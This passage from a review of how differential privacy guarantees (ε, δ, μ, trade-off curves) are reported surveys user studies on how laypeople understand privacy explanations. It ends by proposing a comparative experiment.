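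They disagree more directly about whether ε allows comparisons. Five experts valued it for interpreting or comparing systems, and one called it "a Rosetta Stone" for the different kinds of differential privacy. However, μ and ρ can be converted into ε, but an (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero cannot be converted back. One of the five also warned that people would compare the numbers and perhaps draw the wrong conclusions.

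For technical readers, a full second layer would settle most of this disagreement. If it names the mechanism and gives the noise scale, sampling rate and number of steps, a specialist can compute μ or the whole curve, whichever figure appears at the top. Kaissis and colleagues found that runs with the same ε and δ differed in how well they resisted attacks. This contradicts a possible argument, raised by one expert, for leaving out such settings because the overall guarantee already contains enough information.

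People who read only the first layer would see ε without the second-layer details that make it meaningful, and the experts doubted that the public could interpret ε. Replacing ε with μ would remove the dependence on δ, but μ is just as unfamiliar.

Neither figure is useful without the unit of privacy. A participant in Nanayakkara and colleagues' study gave the example of a guarantee for each user on each day, which eventually becomes meaningless against an attacker who can follow the same user over time. Suppose a company publishes statistics every day with fresh Gaussian noise, and each release has μ = 0.2 for each user. An attacker with a 1% false-positive rate can then detect at most 1.7% of the users in one day's data. If every release for a year includes the same person, μ grows to 0.2 × √365 ≈ 3.8, and the limit rises to 93%.

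Both limits are exact, and the company could publish an exact trade-off curve for either one, but a reader who mistook the daily curve for a yearly one would still underestimate the risk more than fiftyfold. Critics of the urban mobility dataset would still have needed to know what one unit of privacy covered, even if the dataset had been published with μ, ρ or a full curve.

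## Experiments on explaining privacy guarantees to the public

The experts whom Dibia and colleagues interviewed doubted that the public could interpret ε. In experiments by several teams, people without training read a description of differential privacy and answered questions about it, often scoring no better than they would by guessing. Participants understood some formats much better than others, but the descriptions that made them feel confident were often not the ones they understood. The experiments did not cover δ.

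### What everyday descriptions suggest

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academic papers, and assembled six short ones to represent the main themes. One calls it the gold standard, another mentions statistical noise, and a third says that joining a dataset carries almost no risk. None gives ε or says who holds the raw data.

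The second omission matters because organisations use differential privacy in two ways. In the central model, the organisation collects exact answers and adds noise to what it publishes. In the local model, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, so the organisation never has the exact answers. Both protect against someone who reads the published charts, but only the local model protects against a hacker, a court order or a curious employee.

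The team surveyed 1,208 US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and asked them to imagine a request to share their salary or medical records. Each read one of the six descriptions or, in the control group, none, and then judged whether various leaks could happen. The "almost no risk" description made people more likely to expect protection from hackers (odds ratio 2.58), law enforcement (1.86) and organisations that receive the data later (2.27), but all three expectations are wrong in the central model. If 20% of the control group expected a protection, an odds ratio of 2.58 would mean that 39% of those who read the description did.

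None of the descriptions significantly changed people's willingness to share, though they did care about privacy. In a separate survey of 1,216 people, among those who worried about hacking, the odds of sharing were three times as high when they read that there was no risk of it as when they read that the risk was high.

In 2020, Aiping Xiong and colleagues found that a promise of differential privacy did make people more willing to share sensitive data. But they showed the description again to anyone who failed a comprehension question, and excluded those who failed twice. Their result therefore applies to people who have studied the text, unlike the 2021 result, which applies to people who come across it in passing, as most do.

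### Percentages borrowed from medicine

Franzen, Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues (2022), in *Am I Private and If So, how Many?*, adapted formats that doctors use to tell patients about side effects. They converted ε into the highest chance that an attacker who starts with even odds guesses correctly, 1/(1 + e^(−ε)). At ε = 0.1 this chance is 52.5%, which they presented as "52 %" or "26 out of 50". In two of the six numerical notices, they added that the chance was already 50% without the data. A seventh notice, adapted from Xiong and colleagues, had no numbers.

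Each of the 343 participants saw one notice in a story about a ride-sharing app, rated their own understanding from 1 to 7, and answered four true-or-false questions. They answered an average of 1.74 questions correctly, below the 2 expected from guessing, and scores did not differ significantly between notices. Self-rated understanding averaged 5.60 for the notice without numbers and between 4.58 and 5.11 for the others, but only the 4.58 rating was significantly lower.

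The wording may have contributed. The numerical notices said that at most 52% of statistics "will reveal whether you visited a location". Random guessing is right half the time, so 52% is a very strong guarantee, but a reader who doesn't know the baseline is 50% could easily take it for a better-than-even chance of exposure. The questions also covered general properties of differential privacy, not the size of the risk, so the experiment can't show whether the numbers conveyed how strong the protection was.

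On a standard test of numeracy, the ability to work with numbers and probabilities, 175 participants fell into the lowest of four levels. For several notices, people with fairly low numeracy rated their understanding higher than people with fairly high numeracy did. This pattern was significant for only one notice, so it needs confirming. Franzen and colleagues worry that overconfident readers will not look for the further information they need.

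### Odds for each choice

Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, explained ε to 963 US adults through a story about a workplace survey. An employee wants to answer "no" when asked whether her manager supports her. The manager, who may retaliate, knows that everyone else will answer "yes" and thinks she is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no". He will receive the number of "no" answers with Laplace noise added.

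One group read the odds for each choice. At ε = 0.5, if the employee stays out of the survey, 39 of every 100 reports the company might send would make the manager think she had answered "no". If she takes part, 61 of every 100 would. The numbers follow from ε in four steps:

1. The true number of "no" answers is 0 without her and 1 with her, so the sensitivity is 1 and the noise has scale 1/ε = 2.
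2. The manager's best strategy is to suspect her whenever the reported number is above 0.5, the midpoint.
3. Laplace noise exceeds 0.5 with probability ½ · e^(−ε/2) = ½ · e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.39. This is the chance that he wrongly suspects her if she stayed out.
4. If she takes part, he suspects her unless the noise is below −0.5. That also has probability 0.39, which leaves 0.61.

The two numbers are therefore a false-positive rate and a true-positive rate. The table compares them with values from the formula that Franzen and colleagues used. The formula gives higher values because it covers every mechanism with the same ε.

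| ε | Suspected if she stays out | Suspected if she takes part | Highest chance of a correct guess, any mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 in 100 | 52 in 100 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 39 in 100 | 61 in 100 | 62% |
| 2 | 18 in 100 | 82 in 100 | 88% |
| 4 | 7 in 100 | 93 in 100 | 98% |

A second group saw the same odds with a grid of 100 icons, and a third saw five example reports for each choice, some with fractional or negative counts. One of the two control groups had no privacy protection in its story, and the other read a text adapted from Xiong and colleagues that did not mention ε.

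Participants answered two true-or-false questions: whether the manager was more likely to suspect the employee if she answered "no", and whether he was more than twice as likely to. Compared with the example reports, the odds of a higher score were 4.7 times as high with the text that gave odds and 7.6 times as high with the icons. Readers of the example reports scored lower than even the control group without protection. Participants with higher numeracy scored higher, with an odds ratio of 2.23.

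The questions favoured the odds formats, because their readers could answer both questions by comparing two printed numbers, while readers of the example reports had to work out the answers from ten noisy counts. Even so, people responded sensibly to the strength of the guarantee. Each increase of 1 in ε, which weakens the guarantee, multiplied the odds of sharing by 0.81, so the odds fell by more than half between ε = 0.1 and ε = 4.

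### Who can see the raw data

In *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) returned to the difference between the central and local models. They first interviewed 24 US residents about draft explanations. Five of the eight who saw data-flow diagrams called them confusing. Two thought the "privacy barrier" in the central-model diagram kept hackers out, although the diagram showed hackers on the same side as the raw data.

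The researchers dropped the diagrams and tested a label modelled on food labels. It states whether each of five groups (viewers of charts, hackers, law enforcement, employees and partner organisations) "might" or "will not" be able to see the reader's information. In a survey of 698 people, the researchers used the text by Xiong and colleagues as a baseline and compared it with the label, a short text about how noise protects the data, a metaphor about wearing a disguise, and combinations of the three. Every version with the label raised the average score by 0.95 to 1.26 points out of 5, and no version without it made a significant difference. Scores were 1.17 points lower for the local model than for the central one, because many people did not believe that the local model protected them so broadly.

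Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the label nearly states the answers to the test, but argue that this may be the right test if the purpose is to tell people which leaks are possible. The bigger weakness is that the label leaves out ε. With the local model at ε = 8, someone who hacked the organisation could guess a yes-or-no answer correctly up to 99.97% of the time, yet the label would still say that hackers "will not" see it. The researchers assumed a small ε and recommend adding information about it to the label.

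### Trust without understanding

*The Importance of Being Earnest* (2025) notes that organisations and policymakers promote privacy technologies to increase trust and data sharing. An organisation could therefore prefer the explanation that reassures people most, whether or not they understand it. Nanayakkara and colleagues warn of "privacy theater", which means presenting meaningless protection as meaningful.

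Participants who saw the example reports had the worst comprehension but were the most likely to share their data. Compared with the text that did not mention ε, the odds of sharing were nearly four times as high for the example reports and about twice as high for the two odds formats.

Smart and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well people thought they understood an explanation and their comprehension scores (0.085, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The text about noise combined with the metaphor made people feel they understood more but did not improve their scores. The label combined with the text about noise doubled the odds of trusting the organisation, although comprehension was no better than with the label alone. The increase in trust may be a chance result, because it disappeared when the metaphor was added to the same label and text.

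*Digital Contact Tracing* (2025) reports a similar result from a small study of contact-tracing apps. Of the 46 people who read an explanation of an app's privacy protection, 29 answered more than half of the comprehension questions correctly, but their understanding was not visibly related to their trust in the app.

Participants in the label study, however, were right to trust the local model more, because it protects them more. The level of trust matters less than whether trust falls when the guarantee gets weaker. The fall in sharing as ε rose suggests that showing people numbers can have this effect.

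*Communicating the Privacy-Utility Trade-off* (Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth, 2024) judged explanations by another sensible criterion, whether people's decisions matched their own privacy concerns. Among 378 participants, a graphic of the risk combined with an interactive tool for exploring it worked best. Numeracy again influenced decisions. Explaining the risk did not change how many people donated data, which weakens the argument that honesty drives volunteers away.

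### What a comparison of formats would need

These experiments can show that a description misleads people, or that one wording produces fewer errors than another. They are weaker evidence about real decisions, because the participants were mostly US crowd workers responding to imaginary requests. They also provide little evidence about mechanisms that need a δ.

Gaussian noise with μ = 1 is conventionally reported as ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The formula from the medical-format study turns that ε into a 99% chance of a correct guess. Nanayakkara and colleagues explain that their method also works for Gaussian noise, though they did not test that use with participants. For μ = 1, it gives 31 in 100 for staying out and 69 in 100 for taking part. An organisation could therefore tell the public that the risk from the same release is 99% or 69%.

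The second figure, like any measure of average accuracy, does not show rare, confident detections. Laplace noise with ε ≈ 0.97 would give the same figures, 31 and 69, although it allows far fewer detections at low false-positive rates.

*From Theory to Comprehension* (Nuñez von Voigt, Mehner and Tschorsch, 2024) comes closest to comparing reporting formats. It tested three explanations of pure ε, including the mathematical definition and a version that turns ε into a specific risk. *Visualizing Differential Privacy* reports that infographics improved laypeople's understanding. In *To share or not to share* (2023), each participant made 225 decisions about sharing data at different levels of risk, but the experiment measured willingness to share, not understanding. Other recent work studies different readers, such as the data users working with privacy-protected Wikipedia data in *Having Confidence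 in My Confidence Intervals* (2025).

None of these studies compared an (ε, δ) pair with μ, a trade-off curve or a true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The odds text in effect gives an attack success rate, so there is some evidence that people can use such a rate, but the false-positive rate in that text was between 7% and 48%.

A direct test would use Gaussian noise at, say, μ = 0.5, 1 and 3, and randomly assign participants to one of five descriptions:

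- the (ε, δ) pair, with a sentence explaining each number
- μ, with a scale from private to not private
- a graph of the trade-off curve
- the odds text
- a low-error attack rate (at μ = 1, an attacker who wrongly names 10 of every 1,000 outsiders finds at most 92 of every 1,000 members)

Participants would judge which of two releases protects them better. Some pairs should be the same mechanism reported at two values of δ, such as ε = 4.4 at 10⁻⁵ and ε = 5.8 at 10⁻⁸, so that the right answer is that they protect equally well. Other questions should cover a situation the description does not mention, so that nobody can answer by copying a printed number. The researchers would measure participants' numeracy first, and check whether trust falls as μ rises from 0.5 to 3.

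The test would need about 390 people per format, or nearly 2,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50% to 60%. Correcting for multiple comparisons would raise that number. The medical-format study had 42 to 59 people per notice.
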